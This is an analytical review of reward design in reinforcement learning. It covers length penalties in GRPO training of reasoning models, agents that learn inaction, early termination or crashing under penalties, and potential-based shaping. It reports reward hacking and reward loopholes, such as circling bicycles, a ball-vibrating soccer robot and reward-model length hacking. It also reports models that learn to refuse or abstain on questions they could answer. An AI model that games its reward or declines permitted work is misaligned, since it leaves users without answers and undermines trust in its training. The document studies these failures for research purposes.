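The researchers also tried a plain length penalty, c − 0.3ℓ/L, which applies equally to right and wrong answers. It seemed to work at step 400, when the model had 86.8% accuracy and averaged 3,279 tokens. By step 1,200, accuracy had fallen to 68.0% and the average length to 561 tokens. Accuracy on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, fell from 30% to zero.

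Lee and colleagues found that training collapsed in all eight cases where wrong answers got a continuous length signal, and in one of the six where only correct answers got one or the penalty used a simple threshold. They conclude that penalising the length of wrong answers is the main cause of collapse, and that shortening correct answers too much is another, less predictable cause.

The surviving run with β at zero lost accuracy on harder tests, falling from 30% to 10% on AIME and from 55.3% to 33.2% on OlympiadBench, another set of competition problems. The runs that the researchers classed as collapsed ended with almost the same OlympiadBench scores, between 30% and 33%. MATH-500 may have been too easy to show this decline.

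### Problems with the explanation

According to Lee and colleagues, two effects shorten the answers. In groups with both right and wrong answers, the penalty on wrong ones weakly but steadily favours shorter answers. In groups where every answer fails, they argue, the advantages grow to infinity as the answers approach the same length, because the standard deviation in the denominator goes to zero.

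The advantages can't grow without bound, because in a group of G answers none can exceed √(G − 1) in size, which is 3.87 for a group of 16. The formal argument covers a group of two, where the advantages are always +1 and −1 as long as the lengths differ. With two answers, the standard deviation is half the difference between their lengths, so the proof can't send the standard deviation to zero while keeping that difference fixed.

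Group normalisation multiplies each difference in reward by a factor that can grow without limit as those differences shrink. Wrong answers that differ by 10 tokens therefore get nearly the same advantages as wrong answers that differ by 1,000, and the pressure to shorten stays strong even when there are few tokens left to cut. This is enough to explain how a tiny penalty can keep affecting training without very large updates.

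It is unclear how often this happened in these runs. If the model were 70% accurate on every prompt, a group of 16 would be entirely wrong about four times in a billion. All-fail groups need prompts that the model rarely solves, and the researchers' estimate that 2.8% of groups fail entirely assumes a success rate of 20%. They also report a warning sign about 200 steps before accuracy fell, when all responses within a group received the same reward in more than half of the groups. Such groups have no effect on the update, so this suggests a loss of useful signal rather than a burst of large updates.

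The sign of the β term raises a more serious doubt. For a wrong answer, the printed reward is −β(1 − ℓ/L), which is −β for an empty answer and zero for one that uses all 8,192 tokens, so longer wrong answers score higher. The explanation assumes a reward of −βℓ, under which longer wrong answers score lower. The appendix formulas have the same sign as those in the main text, so this is probably not a single misprint, though the code may differ from both.

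If the code matches the formulas, β worked against the shortening, and the results are compatible with that. Among the three runs with β above zero, average length at step 400 increased with β, from 2,879 to 3,366 to 3,874 tokens, and the run with the largest β collapsed last. Lee and colleagues attribute the timing to early fluctuations, and they may be right, since there was only one run per setting.

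Two published rewards in the comparison have the same problem. As given in the appendix, GRPO-LEAD scores every wrong answer −1, whatever its length. ReCut scores a wrong answer −1 divided by its length, which again favours longer ones. Both collapsed, and the tally counts both among the rewards that penalise wrong answers for length. Of the six rewards in that group whose formulas appear in the paper, only the plain penalty gives longer wrong answers lower scores.

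All six do favour shorter correct answers, and so does the β = 0 reward that collapsed in one run of two, so favouring shorter correct answers is a better candidate for the common cause. This explanation is also consistent with what happens in all-correct groups, where the brevity bonus determines the entire update, whatever its weight. A model with an 88.8% chance of solving each prompt would get all 16 answers in a group right about 15% of the time, and more often if some prompts were easier than others.

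A policy gradient never differentiates the reward, which enters the update only through the advantages. This undermines the argument behind a claim that Lee and colleagues also make, that threshold penalties are immune. They infer that no feedback loop can form because such a penalty is flat on either side of the threshold, so its derivative with respect to length is zero almost everywhere.

Suppose each of the four wrong answers from the first example incurs a penalty of 0.001 only if it exceeds 2,500 tokens. The rewards are 0, 0, −0.001 and −0.001, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, so the enlargement is as strong as before. A threshold penalty is probably still safer, because once all the answers fall below the threshold, their rewards are equal and the pressure to shorten them stops. A continuous penalty always favours the shortest answer.

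### A run that lost points on its own reward

The plain penalty can be used to check whether the reward or the training was at fault. Under c − 0.3ℓ/L, a correct answer scores at least 0.7 and a wrong one at most 0, so no wrong answer can outscore a correct one. Even so, short attempts that are probably wrong could earn more on average than long ones, if the long ones succeed too rarely to offset their larger penalty. The published accuracies and lengths give a rough estimate of the average reward at each stage.

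| Test | Before training | Step 400 | Step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| MATH-Hard | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| OlympiadBench | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| AIME 2025 | −0.19 | −0.13 | −0.07 |

On MATH-500 the estimated reward rose and then fell below its starting value. The model lost 18.8 percentage points of accuracy while reducing its length penalty by about 0.10 points. The policy at step 400 scored higher on the reward as written, but training moved away from it. This looks like a failure of training and resembles the case above in which GRPO favours shorter answers while the average reward falls.

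The estimate has several weaknesses. The model trained on different problems from those in the tests, and it sampled tokens randomly during training, while in the tests it always took the most probable next token. The published lengths include the final response as well as the reasoning, so they overstate the penalty. The test limit was 16,384 tokens, twice the limit on reasoning during training. The figures also come from a single run.

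The errors in length can't reverse the result for MATH-500, though. Even if the final answers had used no tokens, the saving since step 400 would have been 0.12, which is less than the 0.188 lost in accuracy. The conclusion could still be wrong if accuracy on the training problems changed differently from accuracy on MATH-500.

On AIME, the incentive is reversed. At step 400, the model used an average of 11,643 tokens and solved 30% of the problems, and the penalty outweighed the reward for correct answers, so quick wrong answers scored better. A reward can therefore favour serious attempts on most problems and giving up on the hardest ones. If the model applies one habit to all problems, the hardest ones may help push it towards giving up on the easier ones too.

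### ACOER, the adaptive remedy

To prevent both kinds of collapse, Lee and colleagues designed the Adaptive Correct-Only Efficiency Reward, or ACOER. Wrong answers get no length signal. A correct answer of length ℓ scores

1 + αₜ · g(ℓ/Bₜ), where g(x) = log(1 + 5(1 − x))/log 6

The budget Bₜ is 85% of a running average of the lengths of correct answers, with a floor of 512 tokens. The weight αₜ starts at 0.02 and grows by 2% per step as long as accuracy holds. If accuracy drops by 2 percentage points or more over 100 steps, the weight shrinks by 5% per step. It stays between 0.01 and 0.5.

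After 1,200 steps, the model solved 88.4% of MATH-500 with 2,134 tokens, 62% fewer than before training. It matched its original accuracy on OlympiadBench with 46% fewer tokens, and its accuracy on AIME rose from 30% to 36.7%, or two more problems out of 30. Accuracy on the hardest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. Overall, these results are clearly better than those from any of the fixed length rewards.

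Why it worked is less clear. In an all-correct group, αₜ cancels for the same reason that a penalty's weight cancels in an all-fail group, so the control loop can reduce the penalty's effect only in groups that mix right and wrong answers. If accuracy holds, the weight can also climb from 0.02 to 0.5 in about 160 steps, exceeding the fixed weight of 0.3 in the run that collapsed.

The printed formula is incomplete as well. The logarithm is undefined once ℓ reaches 1.2 times the budget, a length only 2% above the running average when the floor doesn't apply. Many correct answers must be longer than that, so a working program needs another rule for them. If that rule gives them all the same score, it may account for much of the stabilising, because long correct answers would no longer be ranked by length.

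The evidence for stability is also limited. Lee and colleagues report each result from a single training run, and the fixed correct-only reward avoided collapse in one of two runs. If ACOER collapsed in half of all runs, there would still be a 50% chance of seeing no collapse in a single run. The researchers acknowledge that they used few seeds and one small model, and that the accuracy gains are too small to be statistically significant.

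### Blaming the optimiser

Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) argue instead, in *DLER*, that length penalties reduce accuracy because of faults in the optimisation, and that the design of the penalty matters much less. They used truncation, a crude penalty that gives a score of zero to any answer longer than 4,000 tokens.

The 7-billion-parameter model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, initially averaged 13,241 tokens on the AIME 2024 competition problems, so a 4,000-token limit made the reward much sparser. At the start of training, all 16 answers scored zero on nearly half of the prompts, mostly because every one exceeded the limit. With ordinary GRPO, the answers became shorter and accuracy on AIME kept falling.

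Liu and colleagues still subtracted each group's mean reward, but divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of the group's own. They also loosened the clipping rule, which limits how far one update can raise a token's probability. The old limit had often applied to words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which tend to open a new line of reasoning. Finally, they discarded prompts whose answers all scored zero or all scored one, and sampled others until the batch was full.

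With batch-wide normalisation alone, accuracy recovered after about 100 steps and ended around 3 percentage points above GRPO at a similar length. With all three changes, the model's AIME score went from 55.4% before training to 55.6%, while its token use fell from 13,241 to 3,230. The researchers then combined their recipe with three more elaborate length penalties. These gave different balances of accuracy and length, but none was better than truncation on both.

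Truncation gives a wrong answer zero at any length, so it can't cause the enlargement in all-fail groups, and these experiments don't test that effect. The change in normalisation would still prevent the enlargement in most batches. Suppose a batch consists of the all-fail group from the first example, with its penalty of 0.001 per 1,000 tokens, and a group with one correct answer and no penalty. The standard deviation across the batch is about 0.31. The shortest wrong answer in the all-fail group now gets an advantage of +0.005 instead of +1.34, while the correct answer in the other group gets +2.45. Advantages in the all-fail group now depend on the size of the penalty. The enlargement would return only if every answer in the batch were wrong.

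Discarding uninformative prompts would help only if the filter checked correctness. With a continuous length penalty, the rewards in an all-fail group differ, so a filter that discards only groups with tied rewards would keep it.

The two diagnoses can be reconciled. Lee and colleagues kept GRPO fixed and varied the reward, while Liu and colleagues mostly varied the optimisation. A tiny penalty has a large effect on training only when the reward separates equally good or equally bad answers by length and the algorithm also divides by the spread of rewards within the group, so changing either one would prevent it. The direct test would be to train with the plain penalty c − 0.3ℓ/L both with and without that division, which neither team did.

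### Length penalties outside mathematics

The plain penalty also succeeded early and later collapsed in a shopping application. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained to predict a shopper's next search from recent clicks and purchases. The model could write a short rationale before its prediction, and label matching, checks against the shopper's behaviour and a judge model together scored the result.

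Training on quality alone raised the quality score from 65.5% to 73.2%, and the median rationale grew from 52 to 62 tokens. With a fixed length penalty on every output, quality reached 72.8% with a median rationale of 6 tokens. As training continued, however, quality fell to 64.8%, slightly below where it began. By then 0.2% of outputs contained a visible rationale, and 10.5% of predictions were invalid or unsupported, compared with 3.6% for training on quality alone.

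The next version penalised length only when the prediction was good enough and the rationale exceeded a fixed budget. It finished at 74.0% with a median of 42 tokens. The most elaborate version adapted the budget to each input and multiplied the quality score by a discount for excess length, so a short rationale could not make up for a poor prediction. It reached 78.6% with 14 tokens.

The first gated version introduced the quality condition and the budget together, so its recovery doesn't show how much the condition contributed. The quality score was also continuous, so quality would normally have varied within a group of poor predictions, and the length penalty wouldn't have determined the update on its own. The collapse is therefore good evidence against a fixed penalty on all outputs, but weak evidence for the all-fail mechanism. The team did not publish its exact optimisation settings,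 so outsiders can't calculate whether the final policy scored higher or lower than the earlier one on the penalised reward.

A length penalty on every answer doesn't always end this way. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) used GRPO with groups of eight to train a model to answer questions about recordings. Their reward includes the term δ(1 − ℓ/L), which favours shorter reasoning whether the answer is right or wrong. Setting δ to 0.15 gave the best results, and reasoning settled at a stable length. Larger values shortened the reasoning too much and lowered accuracy.

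By Lee and colleagues' reasoning, a weight of 0.15 on wrong answers should have been more than enough to cause a collapse. The rest of the reward may explain why it didn't. A judge model also scored each answer against criteria such as whether the reasoning relied on sounds that were in the recording. The system dropped any criterion that all eight answers met or all eight failed. Even when every final answer was wrong, the remaining criteria usually separated the better attempts from the worse ones, so length was not the only source of variance. Those criteria also tended to favour longer reasoning, which opposed the penalty.

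In a project at Tencent, a length penalty made the reasoning longer. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, trained models on open-ended requests, using a reward model that scored each response from −5 to 5. Without a penalty, the visible answers grew rapidly while the reasoning stayed about the same length. The researchers interpreted this as reward hacking, since reward models tend to favour long answers.

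One training run used a penalty that begins when the answer is more than 512 tokens longer than the reasoning and reaches its maximum at 2,048. It also penalised answers of more than 1,024 tokens. With both penalties, reasoning and answers grew together, and the answers stayed shorter than in the run without penalties. The penalties aren't small, since together they can subtract 4 points on a 10-point scale. But the model can avoid the imbalance penalty by reasoning more, which wouldn't help it avoid a penalty on total length. The comparison covers only lengths, so it doesn't show how much the penalties improved the quality of the answers.

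### Answers that shrink without a penalty

If answers get shorter during training, that doesn't prove a penalty caused it. When Lee and colleagues rewarded only correctness and format, the average answer on MATH-500 shrank by 26% in 1,000 steps, with no loss of accuracy. The limit of 8,192 reasoning tokens may have contributed, because a model that reaches it before answering gets no correctness reward.

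At Netflix, the loss of reasoning reduced accuracy, again with no length term in the reward. Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide whether queries and responses met the company's guidelines on matters such as sensitivity, as described in *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*. The models reasoned before answering yes or no, and the reward depended only on whether the answer matched a human label. After about 70 steps of GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B's outputs became much shorter, falling on one task from about 300 tokens to 170. The F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, fell from 0.805 to 0.749, almost the same as the untrained model's 0.748 when it answered without any reasoning.

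The researchers think this happened because the model improved faster by guessing the label than by reasoning about it. A yes-or-no guess is often right, so these rewards were not sparse, and a short guess could compete with a long argument even without a discount for length.

Repeating the training with Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation and also removes a bias related to answer length, gave Qwen an F1 score of 0.758, still well below its starting point. On the same task, Mistral-7B improved under both algorithms, from 0.724 to 0.765 with GRPO and 0.781 with Dr. GRPO. Division by the standard deviation therefore can't be the main cause of Qwen's decline, and the outcome depends on the model as well as the reward. To attribute a collapse to a length penalty, researchers need a comparison run that removes only the penalty.

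## What collapsed policies do: inaction, early exit and abstention

Besides writing less, an agent can avoid a penalty by doing nothing, as legged robots do when they stand still under heavy penalties. It can also end the episode early, delay the penalized part of the task, or decline to answer. A designer can calculate before training when each of these would increase the agent's return, and the calculation often shows whether the fault would lie in the reward or in the learning.

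### Inaction

As in the attempt model, unpenalized inaction scores higher than trying whenever attempts lose points on average. The agent is then in a learning trap if a skilled attempt would still gain points. If the reward consists only of penalties, no attempt can gain points, so unpenalized inaction gets the highest possible score.

Li and Shi tested a reward of that kind by training Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. The reward subtracted points for steps that Lean rejected and paid nothing for finishing a proof. Success fell to essentially zero in all three runs. Inaction and a flawless proof both scored zero, the best possible score, so nothing in the reward favoured the proof, and inaction was in practice a wrong optimum. With three other rewards that contained no penalty, the model kept proving theorems in every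 run. When the reward combined the penalty with credit for good steps, two runs collapsed and the third reached a perfect success rate.

The penalty worked much better alongside a reward for the outcome. On TerminalBench, where an agent carries out tasks by typing shell commands, Li and Shi penalised destructive commands such as dropping a database. Over five runs, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 0.66 violations per episode with the penalty and 3.71 without it. With the penalty, it also issued about 13 productive commands per episode instead of 4, so it wasn't avoiding violations by doing less. It completed about 10% of tasks with the penalty and 12% without, a difference within the variation between runs. With success that low, the experiment can't show whether the penalty would make a more capable agent complete fewer tasks.

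Li and Shi offer four rules for designing such penalties:

1. Penalise a specific action that a program can detect. An agent can avoid a penalty for unproductive steps by taking no steps.
2. Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the compliant alternative, such as reading a file before overwriting it.
4. Make sure that the model sometimes takes the compliant action early in training, if necessary by showing it a few demonstrations, and choose a target that is hard to fake.

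The second rule can't prevent inaction while the agent never succeeds, because the outcome reward then contributes nothing to the update. Li and Shi's own bug-fixing experiment shows this. With their method, an 8-billion-parameter model's productive actions rose to 6.5 per episode in one run and 11.4 in another, compared with 1.5 under the outcome reward alone. The model still fixed practically no bugs, and no more than it did under the outcome reward alone. The agent probably kept working because the method gave credit for running tests and making edits.

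An outcome reward doesn't always prevent collapse either. In a simulation of airline customer service, general rules such as confirming before a risky call led the agent to stop making those calls within a few iterations. Rules taken from the airline's own policy didn't have this effect. One required the agent to look up a reservation before changing it, which a correct change needs anyway. On average, these rules did no better than the outcome reward alone. Li and Shi's standard method keeps the outcome reward. If this experiment kept it too, an agent that confirmed and then made the call would have outscored an idle one, which means that training got stuck on a lower-scoring policy.

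The evidence for the fourth rule is weaker than Li and Shi suggest. They compared penalties set by a fixed rule with penalties based on the model's own judgement of its behaviour. Average success over three runs was 0.33 with the fixed rule and zero with self-judgement. The standard deviation for the fixed rule was 0.47, consistent with one perfect run and two complete failures. Li and Shi also chose all their penalties by hand, and results with the largest model varied so much that they report only which rewards survived.

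### Ending the episode early

Suppose that each step costs c, an episode lasts up to T steps, the agent reaches a goal worth R with probability q, and quitting costs d. Carrying on earns about qR − cT, while quitting earns −d. So quitting pays roughly when

d < cT − qR

For example, suppose an agent searches a website for a particular page, with a penalty of 0.01 per click and a limit of 50 clicks. It earns 1 point for finding the page and succeeds 5% of the time. The right-hand side of the formula is 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45, so quitting scores better on average if its penalty is less than 0.45. The formula slightly overstates the case for quitting, because a successful search ends early. If success takes 20 clicks, a successful search earns 0.8 and a failed one loses 0.5, for an average of −0.435.

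An agent that always found the page would earn 0.8, more than quitting could ever earn, so this is a learning trap. If quitting is free, the agent has to succeed more than about 38% of the time before searching earns more than quitting. At 0.06 per click, even a perfect search would lose 0.2 points, so free quitting would be the best policy and better learning would not help.

The incentive to quit is usually strongest at the start. After t steps, the agent can't undo the penalties it has already received, so the only benefit of quitting is avoiding the remaining penalty, c(T − t). A designer can remove the incentive by penalising quitting by exactly that amount, so that it scores the same as using up the remaining time without success.

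In the extreme case, reaching the goal earns no reward, quitting carries no penalty and every step is penalized. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves that an ideal agent that knows exactly how its environment works will seek certain immediate termination, which counts as zero, if rewards are bounded and always negative. If rewards are never negative, it avoids termination. Since this agent plans perfectly, the fault is entirely in the reward. *DERAIL* (2020) turns the problem into a test with three states, adapted from an example by Kostrikov and colleagues. The agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a third that ends the episode. It should stay if every step earns +1 and leave if every step earns −1. An algorithm that does well on one version and badly on the other has a built-in bias towards staying or leaving.

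This bias has affected imitation learning, in which an agent learns to copy an expert. In the adversarial form, a second network scores how closely the agent's behaviour resembles the expert's, and the scoring formula can make every score negative or every score positive. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) compared the options in several small environments. Negative scores worked well where only completing the task could end the episode. In GoToDoor, where episodes can end in several ways, agents trained on negative scores had shorter episodes than those trained with a neutral formula, but succeeded less often. This suggests that the scores favoured ending the episode over completing the task, because the agent received no separate reward for the right ending. The evidence is not conclusive, since the scores also depended on how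 expert-like each action was and changed as the second network learned.

### Putting off the cost

With positive scores, agents in the same experiments used all their time in every environment and never learned the task. Each extra step earned more reward, so finishing early reduced the total.

Penalties can also cause delay. Rudin and colleagues trained a robot that waited and then sprinted to its target, because discounting gave later penalties less weight. The reward came at a fixed time, so waiting did not delay it. With γ = 0.99, waiting 100 steps increases the discounted return even if the late sprint incurs up to 2.7 times the penalty of a steady walk. The robot still reached its target, so this was not a collapse, but better training would only have made it wait more reliably. To discourage waiting, they added a penalty for moving at less than 0.1 metres per second while more than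 half a metre from the target.

If the reward came on arrival instead, waiting would postpone the reward as well. Waiting would then increase the return only if the rest of the episode had negative value. This is also the condition for inaction, because an agent that prefers to wait at every step never starts.

### Crashing or staying parked

A crash ends a drive early, so anyone who trains a driving agent has to decide how heavily to penalize it. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications and could calculate scores for a car that crashes halfway to its destination and one that never leaves its parking space under nine reward functions. The crash scored higher under seven of them.

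They then worked out how often a car could crash before staying parked scored better. If parking scores 0, a safe trip 1 and a crash −k, driving has the higher expected score only when the chance of a safe trip exceeds k/(1 + k). Under even the strictest of the nine functions, driving still outscored parking at about 2,000 times the researchers' rough estimate of the crash rate for drunk Americans aged 16 or 17. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.

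A realistic penalty could cause the opposite problem. With a crash penalty of 999, driving scores better than staying parked only if the chance of arriving safely is above 99.9%, so a beginner would do better to stay parked. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this objection and suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as driving improves. A reliably safe driver would still outscore a parked car under the full penalty, so a car that stayed parked would be in a learning trap.

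This trap may help explain why the published penalties were so lenient. Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted them by trial and error until the agent learned to drive satisfactorily. They would soon have changed a penalty that left the car parked. Knox and colleagues object to this practice because it tailors the task definition to one learning algorithm.

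They propose eight checks, including comparing pairs of trips and calculating the tolerated crash rate. Other checks look for loopholes, missing or double-counted outcomes, and shaping terms that might change which policy is best. By their count, at least 13 of the 19 publications used shaping.

### Declining to answer

The sum for the parked car also applies to a language model that is allowed to say "I don't know". Suppose that a correct answer scores +1, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −λ. A model that is right with probability p expects p − λ(1 − p) from answering, so answering pays only when

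p > λ/(1 + λ)

The threshold is 50% for λ = 1, 80% for λ = 4 and 90% for λ = 9.

If a model has a 10% chance of being right on every question, answering at λ = 1 scores −0.8 on average, and any penalty above 1/9 makes declining better. Declining everything is then the best response to what the model can currently do, but it leaves the model stuck if further training could have raised its accuracy enough to make answering better. A model could also have 10% accuracy because it knows a tenth of the answers and is wrong about the rest. Its best policy would be to answer only the questions it knows, for an average of +0.1, so declining everything would waste knowledge it already has.

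GRPO can reinforce declining even in groups that contain a correct answer. In a group of eight responses at λ = 1, with one correct, one declining and six wrong, the advantages are +2.33 for the correct answer, +0.90 for declining and −0.54 for each wrong answer. Declining gets a positive advantage whenever λ times the number of wrong answers exceeds the number of correct ones. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes groups with at least one correct answer as discouraging abstention, but at λ = 1 that holds only if correct answers outnumber wrong ones.

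Their results are nonetheless among the best evidence for penalising errors. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and compared the three-way reward at λ = 1 with a two-way reward that treated declining as an error. The table includes results on CRAG with retrieved documents and on MuSiQue without them. MuSiQue is a harder set that the model did not train on.

| Test and training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
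|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG, before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| CRAG, two-way reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| CRAG, three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| MuSiQue, before training | 10.5% | 64.7% | 24.8% |
| MuSiQue, two-way reward | 16.4% | 83.6% | 0% |
| MuSiQue, three-way reward | 8.2% | 16.0% | 75.8% |

On CRAG, the three-way reward lowered accuracy by 3.7 points compared with the two-way reward and halved the errors. On MuSiQue, where the model began at about 10%, it declined three-quarters of the questions, and the share of its answers that were right rose from 14% to 34%. That is still below the 50% threshold, so even after training with the penalty the model answered too often and would have scored higher by declining everything.

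Changing the score for declining moves the threshold. If declining scores a, the threshold becomes (a + λ)/(1 + λ). At λ = 1, this is 25% for a = −0.5 and 75% for a = +0.5. On CRAG, moving from the lower score to the higher raised the share of questions that Wei and colleagues' model declined from 15.4% to 33.7% and reduced errors from 26.9% to 15.8%.

Instructions alone achieve much less. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models of the time that a wrong answer carried a penalty of up to 100 points. The models typically declined less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-4B on difficult mathematics problems with various values of the penalty, λ. At λ = 1, errors fell to 6.25%, from 11.4% with no penalty, and correct answers fell by only about one point, to 87.6%. At λ = 10, errors fell to 2.75%, but the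 model declined 34% of the problems and correct answers fell to about 63%.

Whether that is too cautious depends on how harmful an error is in use. If a wrong answer deserves a penalty of 10 points, the λ = 10 model averages about +0.35 per problem and the model trained without a penalty averages about −0.25. If it deserves a penalty of 1 point, the λ = 10 model averages 0.60 and the λ = 1 model averages 0.81.

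A model can also learn to refuse questions that it could have answered. In *Reward Shaping for Robust Refusal in Small Language Models*, Rajapakse and de Rijke (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B to answer from documents and to refuse when the documents lacked the answer. A correct response, including a correct refusal, earned a bonus, and an incorrect one lost the same amount. If a third of the questions are unanswerable and the model can't tell which, always refusing earns more than always answering whenever the model's accuracy on the answerable questions is below 50%.

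Correct refusals rose from 63% to 95%. But the model also refused more answerable questions. On average, its refusal rate on these rose from 10% to 36% when it had only the relevant documents, and from 17% to 47% when irrelevant ones were mixed in. On StrategyQA, a set of questions that require implicit reasoning, it refused 92% with irrelevant documents included. On BeerQA, the source of its training questions, the rates were 11% without irrelevant documents and 29% with them, so much of the problem came from applying the habit of refusing to unfamiliar questions. The reward penalised a wrong refusal as much as a wrong answer, so it did not favour refusing nearly everything. An extra reward for reasoning that was relevant to the question reduced the average refusal rates to 28% without irrelevant documents and 36% with them.

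### When a model declines everything

Mohamadi and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles. At λ = 10, the model declined 97% of the easier puzzles around step 80, but recovered and declined only 10% by step 300. At λ = 20, the largest penalty, it collapsed and ended up declining everything.

The published scores suggest that this collapse was a learning trap. Graded with a penalty of 20, the λ = 10 model averaged 0.559, while a model that declines everything averages zero, so the same network had learned a higher-scoring policy under a smaller penalty. However, these scores leave out the penalty for badly formatted answers, which was 10 points at λ = 20. If more than about 5.6% of the λ = 10 model's answers were badly formatted, declining everything in the correct format would have scored higher.

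In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested whether starting accuracy predicts such a collapse. Qwen2.5-1.5B correctly answered 70.1% of its grade-school math training problems, which puts the break-even penalty at 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. With a penalty of about 9, the model almost stopped answering in both runs. With a penalty of about 2.9, slightly above break-even, it kept answering in the only run.

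They explain that such runs survive when the model improves before it gives up. They tested this on a logic task in which the model could take a fixed reward without any check or attempt an answer that a program would verify. In comparison runs, a lottery replaced the verified reward and gave it at the model's initial success rate, so improving could not raise the model's reward. Below the break-even point, all nine lottery runs collapsed. Of the nine matching runs with a real check, five survived, two collapsed and two ended in between. The chance to improve made the difference, as expected in a learning trap.

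Many training set-ups include a safeguard that might seem to prevent this, a KL penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, prove that it can fail just when the model needs it. Let v be the log-odds of answering a question, so that the probability of answering is σ(v) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ). Let v₀ be the starting log-odds, q the chance that an answer is right, and β the weight of the KL penalty. The gradient with respect to v is

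σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) · [(1 + λ)q − λ − β(v − v₀)]

The first part of the bracket is the expected score for answering, and the last part is the pull back towards the starting model. The factor in front shrinks towards zero as the model stops answering, which weakens both. It is the same factor as p(1 − p) in the two-parameter attempt model.

If the model had separate log-odds for each question and β were small, it would learn to answer only the questions above the threshold. It collapses because questions share parameters, so losses on hard questions also make it less likely to answer easy ones. Collapse also requires that answering every question loses points on average.

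Che and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard factual questions. They tracked the model's probability of answering 500 held-out questions that it could answer well. Within ten updates, the median fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In matching runs that ignored the rewards from hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. The best policy would have answered the easy questions, so this is a clear learning trap. The average reward rises towards zero as the model stops answering, which makes the trap easy to miss.

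A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast and almost never answered for about 6,000 updates. Its median probability of answering then recovered to 1.0, but the average reached only 0.65. The model in these experiments had to choose between answering and refusing with its first token, so they don't show whether refusals in free text would behave the same way.

GRPO changes the break-even accuracy for answering once answers become rare. If only one response in a group of G is an answer, its advantage is √(G − 1) when it is right and −√(G − 1) when it is wrong. The penalty's size, λ, cancels, as it does with length penalties in all-fail groups, so the break-even accuracy is 50% instead of the 82% intended at λ = 4.5. A model that almost always abstains would therefore learn to answer questions that it gets right 60% of the time, even though abstaining on them has a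 higher expected reward.

Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL avoided collapse because its training questions were probably easy enough that a model would gain points by answering all of them. That fits Llama with retrieved documents, which scored slightly above zero on CRAG before training. It fits less well with Qwen2.5-7B without documents, which started with 30.6% right and 48.1% wrong. After training it had 24.9% right and 8.7% wrong, so it declined two-thirds of the questions but still answered the rest. Test scores are only a rough guide to how hard the training questions were, but these suggest that a negative average score isn't enough to cause collapse if the model can quickly learn to tell hard questions from easy ones.

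Che and colleagues address this by making the model answer every question during training and report its confidence separately. They reward correct answers and accurate confidence, and the developer applies the confidence threshold only when the model is in use. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of questions that passed the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. A small added component read the confidence from the model's internal activations, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model could state its confidence reliably in words.

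## Potential-based shaping and its guarantee

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal at the same time. In their first experiments, they gave it a bonus for driving towards the goal but no penalty for driving away. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their report that the agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. The agent earned the bonus on the part of each lap that brought it closer to the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

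*Shaping* (Parr, 2024) describes a soccer robot with a similar problem. The robot earned one reward for scoring and another for getting the ball. It "vibrated" against the ball, touching it over and over, and never tried to score.

If an agent gets a bonus for making progress, it can earn the bonus, undo its progress without a penalty and earn the bonus again. Potential-based shaping prevents this by subtracting as much reward for lost progress as it adds for progress made. A theorem from 1999 guarantees that such a term leaves the best policies unchanged. The guarantee doesn't cover most penalties for energy, tokens or tool calls, because the agent never gets those points back.

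### A loop with numbers

In an example from Klassen's slides, a bicycle can be in any of four positions in a row, with the goal just beyond the last one. Each move earns −1 point, except the move into the goal, which earns 100. There is no discounting (γ = 1). To speed up learning, a designer might add 3 points for every move to the right except the one into the goal. The potential-based version also subtracts 3 points for every move to the left.

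| Reward | Move right | Move left | Right and back | Far left to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | −1 | −1 | −2 | 97 |
| With the simple bonus | +2 | −1 | +1 | 106 |
| With the potential-based bonus | +2 | −4 | −2 | 106 |

With the simple bonus, an agent gains a point on each round trip, so with unlimited time it can earn more by going back and forth than by reaching the goal. With the potential-based bonus, it loses 2 points on each round trip, as it would with no bonus. This bonus still adds 9 points to every route from the far left to the goal, whether direct or not.

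Discounting can hide the flaw in the simple bonus. At γ = 0.99, going back and forth forever from the far left earns a discounted return of about 51, while riding straight to the goal earns about 103, so the bonus does no harm. Above roughly γ = 0.995, going back and forth earns more, and the reward has the wrong optimum.

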